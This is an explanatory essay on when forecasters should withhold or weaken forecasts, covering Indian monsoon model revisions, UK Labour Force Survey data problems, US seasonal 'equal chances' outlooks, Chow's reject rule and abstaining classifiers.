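For 2002 the IMD forecast rainfall of about 101% of the long-period average, but India received about 81%, a severe drought. In *Monsoon Forecast Much in Advance* (2003), the government's Press Information Bureau blamed the error on factors beyond anyone's control, including global warming, but also announced that the IMD would set aside the old models.

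Down To Earth reported that the India Meteorological Department's new monsoon models kept six of the 16 predictors and dropped the ten that correlated weakly with the monsoon. M. Rajeevan, who ran the department's long-range forecasting division, told the magazine that these ten had been adding "noises" to the forecast. Weak predictors do add noise to a regression fitted to a few decades of data. Six of the ten described conditions in April and May, so dropping them also let the department publish in mid-April instead of on 25 May. An IMD official told Rediff (2003) that the department had found four new predictors that were more reliable.

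The India Meteorological Department (2003) fitted its eight-predictor April forecast model to 1958–1995, tested it on 1996–2002 and reported its error as 5%. In hindcasts, a companion model that produced probabilities for five rainfall categories was correct in eight of nine drought years. The department's mid-season *Long Range Forecast Update for 2003 South-West Monsoon Season Rainfall* (2003) used a ten-predictor model with data up to June.

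The forecasters already knew how the seven test years had turned out when they redesigned the system, so real forecasts were the better test. *IMD's new operational models for long-range forecast of southwest monsoon rainfall* (Rajeevan, Pai and colleagues, 2004) presented the new models and their verification for 2003. The April 2003 forecast was 96% of average rainfall, and the season brought about 102%. In 2004 the department forecast 100%, but India had another drought, with about 87%.

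Climatology, which is 100% by definition, would have been closer in 2003 and equally wrong in 2004. Two seasons are too few to judge a model's skill, but they give no sign that the revision solved the problem. The IMD introduced another statistical system in 2007 and used it to issue its first forecast of a deficient monsoon, for 2015. A strong El Niño was already clear by June that year, and the rains did fall short.

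There was still a sound case for removing the weak predictors. Removing noise makes a forecast less erratic, but it adds no new information about droughts. The four new predictors might have added such information, but they had no real-time record, and the previous replacements had not prevented the failure in 2002.

### When the value is missing altogether

When a reading is missing, perhaps because a buoy has broken, the forecaster can estimate the value and put it into the usual model (imputation), or use a model fitted without that predictor. Deleting the term from the usual model without refitting is a mistake, because the remaining predictors may need new weights.

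In this example, two ocean indices have a correlation of 0.5 and a weight of 0.4 each, and every variable again has a variance of 1. With both readings, the mean squared error is 0.52. If the second reading is missing and the forecaster sets it to its average, the forecast is 0.4 times the first index and the error rises to 0.68. Because the indices are correlated, a better estimate of the second is half the first. Putting that into the old model gives a forecast of 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.6, times the first index, and an error of 0.64. Fitting a new model to the first index alone gives the same weight and error.

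In linear regression, then, a good imputation and a model fitted without the predictor give the same forecast. But a forecaster who treats the imputed value as observed will understate the uncertainty, reporting the full model's error of 0.52 when the true error is 0.64.

The two methods can differ in nonlinear models. *Handling Missing Values when Applying Classification Models* (Saar-Tsechansky and Provost, 2007) compared them mainly on classification trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. It tested two kinds of imputation, one that fills in a predicted value and another that follows every branch the case might have taken and combines the answers. Models fitted without the missing predictor consistently did better than both. The paper also found evidence that these results extend to averaged collections of trees and to logistic regression.

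Dropping missing predictors can require many models, because each combination of available predictors needs its own. Ten predictors, any of which might be missing, have 1,024 possible combinations. A forecaster who loses data from one buoy can fit the model needed that day, but a system that handles thousands of incomplete records may have to impute the missing values for the rarer combinations.

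Both approaches are riskier when a value is missing for a reason related to the outcome. If restaurants with dirty kitchens are more likely to refuse an inspection, filling in the average score for those that refuse will make them look cleaner than they are. The refusal is informative, so the model should include it as a predictor.

### The UK Labour Force Survey

Household surveys have this problem on a large scale. The Labour Force Survey (LFS) is the source of the UK's official employment and unemployment rates. Its response rate fell from 47.6% in mid-2013 to as low as 14.6% a decade later, according to *The UK's flagship labour force survey may be getting more reliable* (Thomas, 2026), an article on the site of the payroll company Deel. The problem became acute in the data for August 2023, and the Office for National Statistics (ONS) suspended the estimates due that October and set out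 a plan to restore them (ONS, 2023).

ONS replaced them with three headline figures derived from tax and benefit records. These were not enough for some users. The Institute for Employment Studies' *October Labour Market Statistics* (2023) said the institute would not produce its usual briefing because it had no data on different groups of people. The survey and other sources also differed on employment growth since the pandemic. FE News reported that the old LFS showed no increase, whereas other data showed an increase of a million.

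Tax and benefit records also measure something slightly different from unemployment as internationally defined, which means being without a job, looking for work and available to start. The Economics Observatory argued that the country still needs a survey because these records cannot supply measures that fit the international definitions.

ONS resumed publication in February 2024, but publications that use the survey lost their status as accredited official statistics. From October 2023 it had been trying to get more responses by paying respondents more, using more interviewers and, from January 2024, enlarging the sample. ONS (2026) counted 80,078 responses in January–March 2026, including imputed ones, compared with about 44,200 at the low point in 2023 and 84,100 at the end of 2019. The confidence intervals for the employment and inactivity rates have returned to their pre-pandemic width,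 but the interval for unemployment is still wider.

The response rate has recovered much less. For the same quarter, ONS (2026) reported 25.1% for Great Britain without imputed households and 28.8% with them. A larger sample reduces random error but not the bias that arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't. Unemployed people made up 2.2% of those who dropped out between the first and last interviews and 1.8% of those who answered every time. ONS weights the sample to match the population's known characteristics, which can correct part of such a bias, but nobody can check the rest directly.

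An error in May 2026 led to an unplanned comparison of two ways to handle missing answers. ONS's *Learning from an operational issue temporarily impacting LFS data* (2026) traces the error to how managers had allocated telephone interviewers' time. The Labour Force Survey interviews each household five times at three-month intervals, so ONS could carry forward many of the missing answers from the previous interview. ONS then simulated the same loss 10,000 times for each of three earlier periods, and found that the average effect on the employment, unemployment and inactivity rates was close to zero. The effect on average weekly hours was slightly larger, at about three minutes in two of the periods, possibly because the carried-forward answers came from weeks with fewer holidays.

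ONS then tried the opposite approach for March–May 2026. It removed about 4,000 carried-forward cases at random and reweighted the rest of the sample.

| Rate, ages 16 to 64 | With carried-forward answers | Reweighted without them |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 75.04% | 75.22% |
| Unemployment | 4.87% | 4.76% |
| Economic inactivity | 21.12% | 21.02% |

The gaps are small, but 0.1 percentage points is a third of the quarterly fall in unemployment that ONS reported that November. ONS also could not identify the affected households, so the comparison assumes those households resembled the rest of the sample. Agreement between the two methods is reassuring about the choice of method, but it is much weaker evidence that either result is right.

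By November 2026 most users were keeping the survey and reading it alongside other signals. ONS recommends using it with payroll data, benefit claimant counts and a separate measure of jobs. Those signals still conflicted. According to FE News' *ONS Labour Market November 2026* (2026), the LFS unemployment rate fell 0.3 points to 4.6% in July–September, while the number of employees on payrolls fell by 32,000. ONS attributed part of the fall in the survey's unemployment rate to rotation, because the households leaving the sample had higher unemployment than those joining it.

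The Bank of England goes further and calculates a substitute for one Labour Force Survey (LFS) series. Its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) says that the survey's low response rates can cause volatility and possibly bias, so Bank staff estimate underlying employment growth from the movements that several other surveys have in common. Their estimate for the three months to October was 0.2%, compared with an LFS figure of 0.3% for the three months to August. The substitute still depends on the LFS, since staff scale it to match the survey's employment growth over 2000–2019. Using that period avoids much of the recent deterioration in the LFS, but it assumes that the relationship between the other surveys and employment has not changed since 2019.

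A permanent replacement for the Labour Force Survey is at least a year away. OSR's *Update report Labour Force Survey Transformation* (2026), from the UK's statistics regulator, describes a new survey that people answer mainly online, with a core questionnaire of about 15 minutes. An assessment in July 2026 found that the new survey was not ready. McKeown and Lambert (2026), in *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey*, plan another full assessment for July 2027 and, if the evidence supports it, a switch in November 2027. ONS will not seek to regain accreditation for the old survey. The delay also hurts data quality, because running two large surveys side by side strains both.

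## Issuing equal chances in seasonal climate outlooks

When reweighting and replacing predictors still leaves no reason to favour any outcome, seasonal forecasters usually issue equal chances. The US Climate Prediction Center (CPC) does so routinely. Meyer, Hemauer and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of the 10 Years of Seasonal Climate Outlooks*, examined the outlooks for Wisconsin and neighbouring areas from December 1994 to October 2004. Equal chances made up 64.5% of the temperature outlooks and 84.3% of the precipitation outlooks (4,368 of each).

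### From the forecasting tools to the map

On the third Thursday of each month, the CPC issues 13 outlooks for temperature and 13 for precipitation, according to the Climate Prediction Center's *Three-Month Climate Outlooks (Contiguous U.S. and Alaska)*. Each covers three months. The first period begins about two weeks after publication and the last begins about a year later. For each outlook, the forecasters go through four steps:

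1. They set the boundaries of the three categories from a 30-year record, which since May 2021 has been 1991–2020.
2. They compare their forecasting tools. For roughly the first six periods, these include dynamical models, which simulate the ocean and atmosphere, and a "consolidation" that weights several tools by their past skill. For later periods they rely more on a statistical tool that combines the expected effect of ENSO with the recent trend.
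3. They decide whether the evidence favours one category, and how strongly.
4. They work out the other two probabilities from a fixed rule.

According to the Climate Prediction Center (CPC), when forecasters raise the probability of one extreme, they usually lower the opposite extreme by the same amount and leave near normal at 33.3%. A single number on the map is then enough to work out all three probabilities. The opposite extreme would reach zero when the favoured one reached 66.7%, so for favoured probabilities of 70% or more, the CPC fixes the opposite extreme at 3.3% and lowers near normal instead. If forecasters favour near normal, they lower both extremes equally.

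| Forecast | Below normal | Near normal | Above normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Above normal favoured at 50% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50% |
| Above normal favoured at 70% | 3.3% | 26.7% | 70% |
| Near normal favoured at 40% | 30% | 40% | 30% |

If no category stands out, the forecasters label the area EC, which replaced the older label CL. Forthun and Meyer studied the outlooks for 1995–2000 in *Evaluation of Seasonal Climate Outlooks for the United States*. During that period, the CPC used CL if its models disagreed or lacked satisfactory skill. Of 84,864 possible outlooks for each variable, the CPC favoured a category in 45% for temperature and 23% for precipitation.

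### Three reasons for the same label

Recent outlooks include examples of each of the CPC's reasons for equal chances.

Forecasters may issue equal chances because their tools have too little skill. In May 2025, the Climate Prediction Center gave equal chances for precipitation over most of the country in its longest-range outlooks because forecasts at that range were very uncertain.

The tools may have some skill but conflict. For autumn 2026, El Niño and the dynamical models pointed to a wet season in the Lower Mississippi Valley, but the recent trend there was strongly dry.

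Forecasters may also issue equal chances when their tools work but indicate odds close to one third for each category. In December 2025 the Climate Prediction Center expected the trend to be the main guide to temperature once La Niña had faded. It gave equal chances for much of the north-central United States through the following summer because the trend there was weak.

Conflict is the hardest of the three to justify, because it leads to equal chances only if the forecasters trust the opposing tools about equally. Suppose one tool gives a 50% chance of a wet season, 33.3% near normal and 16.7% dry, and another gives the reverse. An equal-weight average gives exactly one third to each category. But if the forecasters put 60% of the weight on the first tool, the average is 36.7% wet, 33.3% near normal and 30% dry, which is a weak forecast rather than equal chances. Since the CPC weights tools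 by past skill in its consolidation, a disagreement will often leave a small tilt toward one category.

### A neutral Pacific and a very strong El Niño

When the Pacific is neutral, forecasters have one less source of information, but they have others. On 21 August 2025, ocean temperatures in the main region used to monitor ENSO were 0.3°C below average, well within the neutral range. The Climate Prediction Center still favoured above-normal temperatures for September to November across most of the United States, with chances of 60% to 70% in parts of the Southwest and Northeast. In both regions, the forecasting tools gave consistent results and the recent trend was warm. The Southwest also had dry soil and a forecast of below-normal rain, and the Northeast had unusually warm water offshore.

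Equal chances for temperature covered only the northern Plains and northeastern Alaska. Model forecasts were less certain for the northern Plains, possibly because of cool air from the north and the chance that a weak La Niña would form before winter.

The forecasters also favoured a category for precipitation in many places. They expected a dry autumn from the Southwest to the Tennessee Valley, citing the models, dry soil and, further east, the trend. They favoured a wet autumn along the southeastern coast, although the models showed no coherent signal there, because they expected an active Atlantic hurricane season.

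A year later, the Climate Prediction Center prepared its outlook for the same three months with a powerful El Niño under way. It put the chance of a very strong event above 90%, and the chance of one stronger than any since 1950 at 69%. Even so strong a signal was of little help in forecasting temperature, because El Niño has little effect on it in autumn. The most similar past events had brought anything from a cold eastern half of the country to warmth almost from coast to coast. The forecasters therefore relied mostly on the warming trend, as they might have done in a neutral year, and gave equal chances in and around the Ohio and Tennessee valleys, where that trend was relatively weak. Their highest chances of warmth were above 50%, compared with 60% to 70% the year before.

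El Niño gives forecasters more information about autumn rain, but in one area it made the forecast less definite. In August 2025 the CPC favoured a dry autumn in parts of the Lower Mississippi Valley. In August 2026 it gave the valley equal chances, because the wet signal from El Niño opposed the dry trend and similar past events suggested that the heaviest rain would arrive later in the cold season. An active ENSO can therefore be a reason to issue equal chances, and a neutral ENSO is not a sufficient reason by itself.

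### Where the skill has come from

Studies of past outlooks help show which signals are reliable. In *The First Decade of Long-Lead U.S. Seasonal Forecasts*, Livezey and Timofeyeva (2008) analysed the CPC's outlooks from December 1994 onward. They found that skill hardly varied with lead time, out to a year, except in cold-season forecasts during strong El Niño or La Niña conditions.

Current weather stops being useful for prediction well before a year has passed, so forecast skill at that range must come from something that changes slowly. Livezey and Timofeyeva concluded that it came from long-term trends, almost entirely associated with climate change. Practically all the remaining skill was in winter forecasts and came from strong ENSO episodes. It extended 6.5 months ahead for precipitation and beyond 8.5 months for temperature.

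They found no material contribution from weaker ENSO episodes or from interactions between the atmosphere and the surface outside the tropics. This is a reason to be cautious about the parts of the August 2025 outlook that relied on soil moisture or coastal water temperatures. The CPC has changed its tools since that first decade, so the old record isn't conclusive about how useful those signals are now. But a forecaster who favours a category because of dry soil alone should have more recent evidence that this signal helps.

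Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *An Analysis of CPC's Operational 0.5-Month Lead Seasonal Outlooks*, studied 15 years of the outlooks with the shortest lead time and found that ENSO and trends were the two dominant sources of skill. Temperature forecasts were more skilful on average than precipitation forecasts, largely because they benefit much more from trends. Precipitation skill depended more on ENSO alone.

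The pattern extends beyond the United States. *Verification of the First 11 Years of IRI's Seasonal Climate Forecasts* (Barnston, Li and colleagues, 2010) evaluated the near-global forecasts that the International Research Institute for Climate and Society (IRI) issued from late 1997 through 2008. Precipitation forecasts for the tropics tended to be more skilful the further the Pacific was from neutral, in either direction. The correlation was 0.54 for forecasts issued two weeks ahead and 0.40 to 0.44 for longer leads. When ENSO was neutral, precipitation skill was close to zero inside and outside the tropics.

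Abstention may partly explain that near-zero skill. The average includes forecasts of climatological probabilities, which have zero skill by definition, and the IRI issued them somewhat more often when it did not expect an El Niño or La Niña. The result suggests that forecasters lost little by abstaining from most precipitation forecasts in neutral periods, though some informative forecasts may still have been useful.

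For temperature, the direction of ENSO matters as well as its strength. El Niño warms the tropics, adding to the warming trend, which makes forecasts of above-normal temperature more confident and more often right. La Niña works against the trend and leaves a smaller net signal. The skill of tropical temperature forecasts correlated closely with the Pacific temperature four months earlier, at 0.80 for the shortest lead.

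The IRI abstained less where it had more skill. The table shows the share of land for which it issued forecasts other than climatological probabilities.

| Forecast | Tropics | Outside the tropics |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, half a month ahead | 77% | 54% |
| Temperature, 3.5 months ahead | 58% | 37% |
| Precipitation, half a month ahead | 44% | 16% |
| Precipitation, 3.5 months ahead | 34% | 10% |

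This evidence supports issuing equal chances for precipitation in a neutral year unless the forecaster has a specific reason to depart from them. Temperature has the opposite default, because the trend remains available and has been one of the two main sources of skill, so a forecaster needs a specific reason to issue equal chances. The CPC's treatment of South Florida in December 2019 fits both defaults, with a warm forecast for temperature and equal chances for rain.

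### Mistaking equal chances for a normal season

One objection to issuing equal chances is that readers take it to mean the season will be near normal. A water manager who reads it that way might plan for ordinary rainfall, even though the forecast gives a two-in-three chance of rainfall outside the near-normal range.

The Climate Prediction Center (CPC) sometimes forecasts near-normal conditions, but this requires different evidence from a forecast of equal chances. In October 2026 it favoured near-normal temperatures for much of the Southeast in November to January, but gave equal chances for the Southwest. Its tools gave mixed results in both regions, but in the Southeast some of the strongest past El Niños had brought near-normal temperatures. Opposing influences can justify a near-normal forecast if they tend to cancel each other out in the actual weather, but not if forecasters merely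 don't know which one will prevail.

Near-normal seasons are also hard to predict. In the outlooks that Forthun and Meyer studied, forecasts of near-normal temperature were right about 29% of the time and forecasts of near-normal precipitation about 25%. Both are below the one third expected by chance.

Research on how people read the maps makes the objection plausible. In *Using Visualization Science to Improve Expert and Public Understanding*, Gerst, Kenney and colleagues (2020) worked with CPC staff to find out what confused users. They interviewed eight federal experts, then held interviews and focus groups with 32 participants and surveyed 131 people, targeting the agriculture, emergency management, water and energy sectors. Finally, they compared the existing maps with redesigned ones in a randomised online survey of users and the general public.

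The redesigned maps significantly improved understanding in both groups, though people still misunderstood some of the ways colours represented probabilities. Gerst and colleagues also cite several earlier studies in which users confused the probability of a category with the size of the change. Such a reader would take a 40% chance of above-normal rain to mean 40% more rain than usual. The same reader could easily conclude that an area with no favoured category will have no change, which is the near-normal misreading. This link between the two mistakes is an inference.

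The CPC's wording can make the confusion worse. In May 2025 it described equal-chances areas partly as places where temperature or precipitation was "expected to be close to the climatological distribution". A specialist knows that the distribution includes hot, cold, wet and dry years, but other readers could reasonably take the phrase as a forecast of average weather.

This objection concerns how the forecast is communicated and does not undermine the forecast itself. If the odds really are one third each, raising the probability of near normal to match readers' expectations would make the forecast wrong. The CPC could instead state all three probabilities and add that they do not favour a normal season. The redesign results are encouraging because they show that changing the presentation can improve understanding without changing the forecast.

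### Discarding weak but useful odds

The other objection is that forecasters who issue equal chances over large areas discard information, because even a small shift in the odds matters to some users. In the earlier example of the Florida grower, a dry winter destroys $9,000 of crops, so equipment that costs $4,000 is worth renting only if the chance of a dry winter exceeds 44%. A forecast of 40% would not change the decision. But if the equipment cost $3,300, the threshold would be about 37%. The grower would then go without the equipment if the forecast were equal chances, whereas a reliable 40% forecast would justify renting it and save $300 on average.

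The strongest evidence for this objection comes from inside the CPC. *Evaluating CPC's Operational Seasonal Temperature Forecasts* (Baxter 2016) compared the official temperature outlooks for 1995–2016 with a rule that always predicted above normal everywhere. Both were scored on how often they got the category correct, on a scale where zero is chance and 100 is perfect. The official outlooks averaged 13.01 and the always-warm rule averaged 21.33. If equal-chances forecasts count as right one third of the time, the outlooks were right about 42% of the time and the rule about 48%.

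The official outlooks scored higher, at 24.36, outside the equal-chances areas, where forecasters had favored a category. After the CPC introduced its consolidation of tools in 2006, it issued equal chances less often and its overall score rose, but its score outside those areas did not improve significantly. Baxter recommended removing equal chances from the temperature outlooks.

Meyer and colleagues had found similar missed opportunities in Wisconsin, where above-normal temperatures often occurred in seasons for which the CPC had issued equal chances. A long record can show that equal-chances forecasts were inaccurate, for example if warm seasons followed them much more than a third of the time. Meyer and colleagues therefore went too far when they called an "accurate" equal-chances outlook an oxymoron on the grounds that it merely predicts randomness.

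One cause of the error was an outdated reference period. Wilks found in *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98* that the outlooks were too cool and too dry, because those years were warmer and wetter than 1961–1990, which the CPC then used to define normal. Peng and colleagues also found that the outlooks reproduced the warming trend but considerably underestimated it. Baxter suggested exploring forecasts relative to a current climatology, which would make equal chances more accurate where the trend is the only known signal.

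There are two good objections to the broader claim that forecasters should always publish a weak tilt. First, a tilt in the wrong direction is worse than none. Forthun and Meyer found that forecasts of below-normal temperature were right only about 25% of the time, so the CPC would have done better with equal chances in those cases. Second, the always-warm rule gives no probabilities, and Baxter claims an advantage for it only when forecasts are scored by counting correct categories. Someone who needs to know how likely a warm winter is would learn little from a map that predicts warmth every year.

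Third, weak odds are useful only if they are reliable. In *Diagnosis of skill variability as a basis for discriminating use*, Timofeyeva and Livezey (2005) warned that believing even marginally skilful forecasts have economic value may be as mistaken as the earlier belief that the CPC's forecasts had none. They favoured using forecasts selectively, based on where and when they had shown skill. If the true chance is still one third despite the 40% forecast, the grower who rents for $3,300 loses $300 on average instead of saving $300.

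The squared-error score used earlier gives a simple rule for such cases. Equal chances always scores 0.667, while a forecast of 40%, 33.3% and 26.7% averages 0.658 if the tilt is real and 0.676 if it is spurious. The possible gain and loss are the same size, so publishing the full tilt improves the expected score only if the forecaster thinks the tilt is more likely than not to be real. A less confident forecaster can still improve the expected score by publishing a smaller tilt. With a 30% chance that the tilt is real, the best forecast is 35.3%, 33.3% and 31.3%, a tilt hardly large enough to be worth mapping.

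Forecasters at the IRI similarly moved their models' probabilities toward climatology. Small tilts away from climatology can bring real but very small gains. Barnston and colleagues found that the IRI's precipitation forecasts at the shortest lead had a global skill of 0.006, meaning their error was 0.6% lower than climatology's. When they shuffled the years 5,000 times to check that this was not luck, no shuffled record did as well. Peng and colleagues also defend the CPC's usually weak probabilities, which matched the observed frequencies fairly well, although the forecasters underestimated the warming and were slightly overconfident about precipitation.

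The objection therefore holds for temperature where a warming trend is well established, and the CPC has largely accepted it in recent outlooks. In May 2025, when the Pacific was neutral, it favoured above-normal summer temperatures across all of the contiguous United States, including the northern Plains, where model skill was weak and forecasters put the chance at only 33% to 40%. For precipitation in a neutral year, the tilts are smaller and their direction is less certain, so forecasters lose much less by issuing equal chances.

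## Setting the threshold for giving no forecast

Whether weak odds are worth publishing depends on how much harm mistakes do and on what happens if the forecaster says nothing. Chow's rule sets a threshold for this choice: the forecaster abstains when the best available answer has a higher expected loss than giving no answer. Chow (1957) derived the rule for machines that read characters on documents such as checks. He aimed to minimise the expected loss from the machine's decisions, and also considered minimising its error rate for a given share of rejected characters.

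### A false all-clear and a false alarm

Suppose a laboratory tests a town's water for contamination. A false all-clear has a loss of 100, because people fall ill. A false alarm has a loss of 10, because the town buys bottled water it doesn't need. Abstaining has a loss of 4, because a second test follows. Correct answers have no loss. If the probability of contamination is *p*, the expected loss is 100*p* for an all-clear and 10(1 − *p*) for an alarm.

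An all-clear has a lower expected loss than abstaining when *p* is below 0.04, and so does an alarm when *p* is above 0.60. The laboratory should abstain when *p* is between those two values.

| Probability of contamination | Cost of all-clear | Cost of alarm | Cost of abstaining | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 9.8 | 4 | All-clear |
| 0.05 | 5 | 9.5 | 4 | Abstain |
| 0.30 | 30 | 7 | 4 | Abstain |
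| 0.70 | 70 | 3 | 4 | Alarm |

A laboratory that couldn't abstain would switch from all-clear to alarm at a probability of 10/110, or about 0.091. Both answers have an expected cost of about 9.1 there, and at any other probability the better answer has a lower expected cost. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice if it costs more than about 9.1. If it costs 8, the laboratory would abstain only between 0.08 and 0.20. In general, if a false all-clear costs *L* and a false alarm costs *F*, the most that abstaining can cost and still be worthwhile is *LF*/(*L* + *F*), which is always less than both *L* and *F*.

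Chow published a simpler version in 1970, in which every error carries a penalty of 1 and abstaining carries a penalty of *c*. With two possible answers, the forecaster abstains when *p* lies between *c* and 1 − *c*, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out. With more answers, the forecaster abstains unless the most probable one has a probability of at least 1 − *c*. In a three-category seasonal outlook with equal chances, any single category would be wrong two times in three, so a forecaster limited to naming a single category should abstain if the penalty for abstaining is less than two thirds of the penalty for an error.

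Correct answers may have a cost too. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives the threshold as how much more abstaining costs than a right answer, divided by how much more a wrong answer costs than a right one. If a right answer costs 1, abstaining 4 and a wrong answer 10, the forecaster should abstain when the chance of error exceeds 3/9, or one third.

To apply Chow's rule, the forecaster only needs to know which side of a threshold the probability is on. The laboratory abstains at both 0.20 and 0.50, so it doesn't need to tell them apart. The same paper therefore overstates the problem when it objects that the rule is optimal only if the forecaster knows the exact probabilities, and that this is impossible in practice.

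Errors in the estimated probability do more harm near the lower threshold than near the upper one. If the laboratory puts the chance of contamination at 0.03 when it is really 0.08, the all-clear has an expected cost of 8, twice the cost of abstaining. If it raises the alarm at an estimated 0.62 when the true figure is 0.57, the error is the same size, but the expected cost is only 0.3 more than that of abstaining. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The laboratory could, for example, lower its all-clear threshold if its past all-clears had been wrong more often than it predicted.

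The cost of abstaining also needs checking, because the figure of 4 assumes that a second test takes place and works. If that test uses the same faulty instrument, the laboratory pays for it and learns nothing. If there is no second test and people keep drinking the water, abstaining costs as much as an all-clear, 100*p*.

### When the probability itself is in doubt

An evaluator whose signal has become unreliable may be unsure what probability to use. Bayesians assign a single probability to each outcome. They hold that, when the losses from each choice are fixed, this doubt justifies waiting only if more information might arrive.

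Suppose one laboratory's long record shows that 3% of samples like today's are contaminated. Staff at another laboratory think there is a 70% chance that their instrument works, in which case the sample is clean, and a 30% chance that it has failed, in which case the sample has a 10% chance of being contaminated. The overall chance of contamination is again 3%. Both laboratories should give an all-clear, because its expected loss is 3 at each, which is less than the loss of 4 from abstaining.

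The doubt matters if the second laboratory can check its instrument first. If the instrument works, the all-clear costs nothing, but if it has failed, the laboratory should send the sample for the second test, at a cost of 4. With the check, the average cost is 0.3 × 4, or 1.2, so the check is worth up to 1.8. The first laboratory has no reason to wait because it has no such check to make.

The best argument for the Bayesian position is that contaminated water does the same harm however the laboratory arrived at 3%. Doubt about that figure can still affect the expected harm. If each laboratory clears 100 samples, both should expect three contaminated ones on average, but the second faces a 30% chance of about ten at once. If a hospital could treat three groups of patients but not ten, ten contaminated samples would do more than three times the harm of three. A Bayesian can account for this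 by assigning greater harm to simultaneous failures, and can then abstain.

The main difficulty is deciding what to base the 70% on. If the evidence fits 50% equally well, using that figure raises the average to 5%, and the laboratory should abstain. A Bayesian can reply that a mistake close to the threshold does little harm, since at 5% the expected loss from an all-clear is only 1 more than from abstaining. This reply is good when the defensible averages are close together, but much weaker when they run from 1% to 30%, because the expected loss from an all-clear could then be anywhere from 1 to 30.

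Defenders of imprecise probabilities say the laboratory should keep the whole range instead of picking a number from it, so they need a rule for acting on a range. The best known is maxmin, which chooses the option whose worst expected result is best. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for it in 1989. With a range of 1% to 30%, the worst expected loss is 30 for an all-clear, 9.9 for an alarm and 4 for abstaining, so the laboratory abstains. It would abstain even if the 4 were the loss from asking people to boil their water, with no further test to come.

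The best argument for maxmin is that a single probability doesn't show whether the odds are known. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse. Maxmin fits both because it ranks bets by their worst case, which favors the bets with known odds. A Bayesian can reply that these preferences may be mistaken even though they are common.

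The disagreement affects what "no verdict" means. For a Bayesian, a forecaster always has some odds, and giving no verdict means choosing not to publish them. On the imprecise view, the forecaster may have no single set of odds to publish. A forecast of equal chances based on 30 years of stable climate would then differ from one made out of ignorance, even though the numbers are the same.

Maxmin's main difficulty is that it considers only the worst end of the range, and the evidence may not determine that end any better than it determines an average. A laboratory with a range of 0% to 5% would abstain because an all-clear could lead to a loss of 5, even if nearly all its evidence pointed to zero.

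Maxmin can also lead someone to refuse a certain gain, as in an argument Adam Elga made in 2010. Suppose one bet wins 3 if the water is contaminated and loses 2 if it is clean, and another does the opposite. Anyone who takes both gains 1 either way. If the probability of contamination ranges from 20% to 80%, each bet has a worst expected result of −1, so someone who applies maxmin to each bet separately refuses both. Defenders of maxmin can reply that the two bets should be judged together, but forecasters rarely know all their future decisions.

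Imprecise probabilities don't by themselves require abstention. A more permissive rule allows any option that is best at some probability in the range. With a range of 1% to 30%, it rules out the alarm but permits both the all-clear and abstention. Someone who says that doubt alone requires withholding a result therefore has to defend both the range and a cautious rule such as maxmin. An evaluator who is waiting for an instrument check doesn't have to, because the Bayesian calculation can justify the delay.

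### Models that learn when to abstain

A forecaster can apply a threshold to any model that produces probabilities. A model can also learn to abstain during training, so that it learns more from the cases it can predict. Barnes and Barnes (2021), in *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for classification problems*, tested this approach, building on work by Thulasidasan and colleagues. They trained neural networks on artificial maps of ocean temperature with realistic spatial patterns. Each map determined an outcome, which the network could either place in one of ten classes or decline to classify by using an eleventh output.

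Training minimises a penalty. If the network gives probability *r* to the correct class and *a* to abstaining, the penalty is:

−ln(r + a) − α ln(1 − a)

The first part of the penalty is small if the network is either right or abstaining. The second part penalizes abstaining, and α sets how heavily. For example, a network that assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct class and 0 to abstaining has a penalty of 0.92. If it moves half of its total probability to abstaining, which leaves 0.2 on the correct class, the penalty becomes 0.36 + 0.69α. This is lower than 0.92 if α is below about 0.81. During training, a controller adjusts α until the network abstains on the share of cases that the user has chosen, so the user never has to set α directly.

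Barnes and Barnes mislabeled the data in three ways. In one test, they gave every case in two of the ten classes a wrong label. In another, they mislabeled a random 5% of all cases. In a third, which imitated ENSO, they kept the correct labels on the 29% of maps with a strong El Niño and mislabeled half of the others. They trained 50 networks for each setting and compared them with ordinary networks whose least confident predictions they discarded after training.

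Both kinds of network were more accurate when they answered fewer cases. At the same coverage (the share of cases answered), the networks trained to abstain were usually more accurate, by up to 4.5 percentage points over the best ordinary network. In the test with 5% wrong labels, the best abstaining network did about as well at 40% to 80% coverage as networks trained without the mislabeled cases.

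These gains over a simple threshold on an ordinary network are modest. The networks also had 8,000 to 32,000 training examples. A seasonal forecaster's record is far too short to provide that many, and the network would have to learn from it both how to forecast and when to withhold a forecast.

More recent work deals with forecasts that cover several periods, some of which may be predictable when others aren't. Stradiotti, Devos and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horizon Time-series Forecasting*, compared rejecting a whole forecast, cutting it off after a certain point, and publishing any unbroken stretch of it. Their method estimates the squared error at each step. To choose a stretch, it adds up the estimated errors in each candidate, subtracts a fixed amount for every step published, and picks the one with the lowest total. The size of that fixed amount determines the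 coverage.

When the method could only accept or reject whole forecasts, it beat three existing methods on 22 of 24 datasets. Its selective risk, the average error on accepted forecasts, was 14% to 19% lower. Letting it cut forecasts off early reduced selective risk by another 7%, and letting it keep any stretch of a forecast reduced it by a further 2%. The last gain was small because uncertainty usually grows with time, so the best stretch normally starts at the beginning.

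### Confident forecasts from a broken signal

Stradiotti and colleagues assume that new data resemble the training data. Their method covers ambiguity rejection, where a model abstains because it cannot reliably predict the outcome from inputs like those it was trained on. It does not cover novelty rejection, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines as abstaining on inputs from a region with little or no training data. Broken sensors are one source of such inputs, according to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021).

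A low-confidence threshold is a poor way to detect novel inputs. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that models that learn only how inputs relate to outcomes generally can't detect when an input is unusual. Logistic regression and standard neural networks are common examples of such models.

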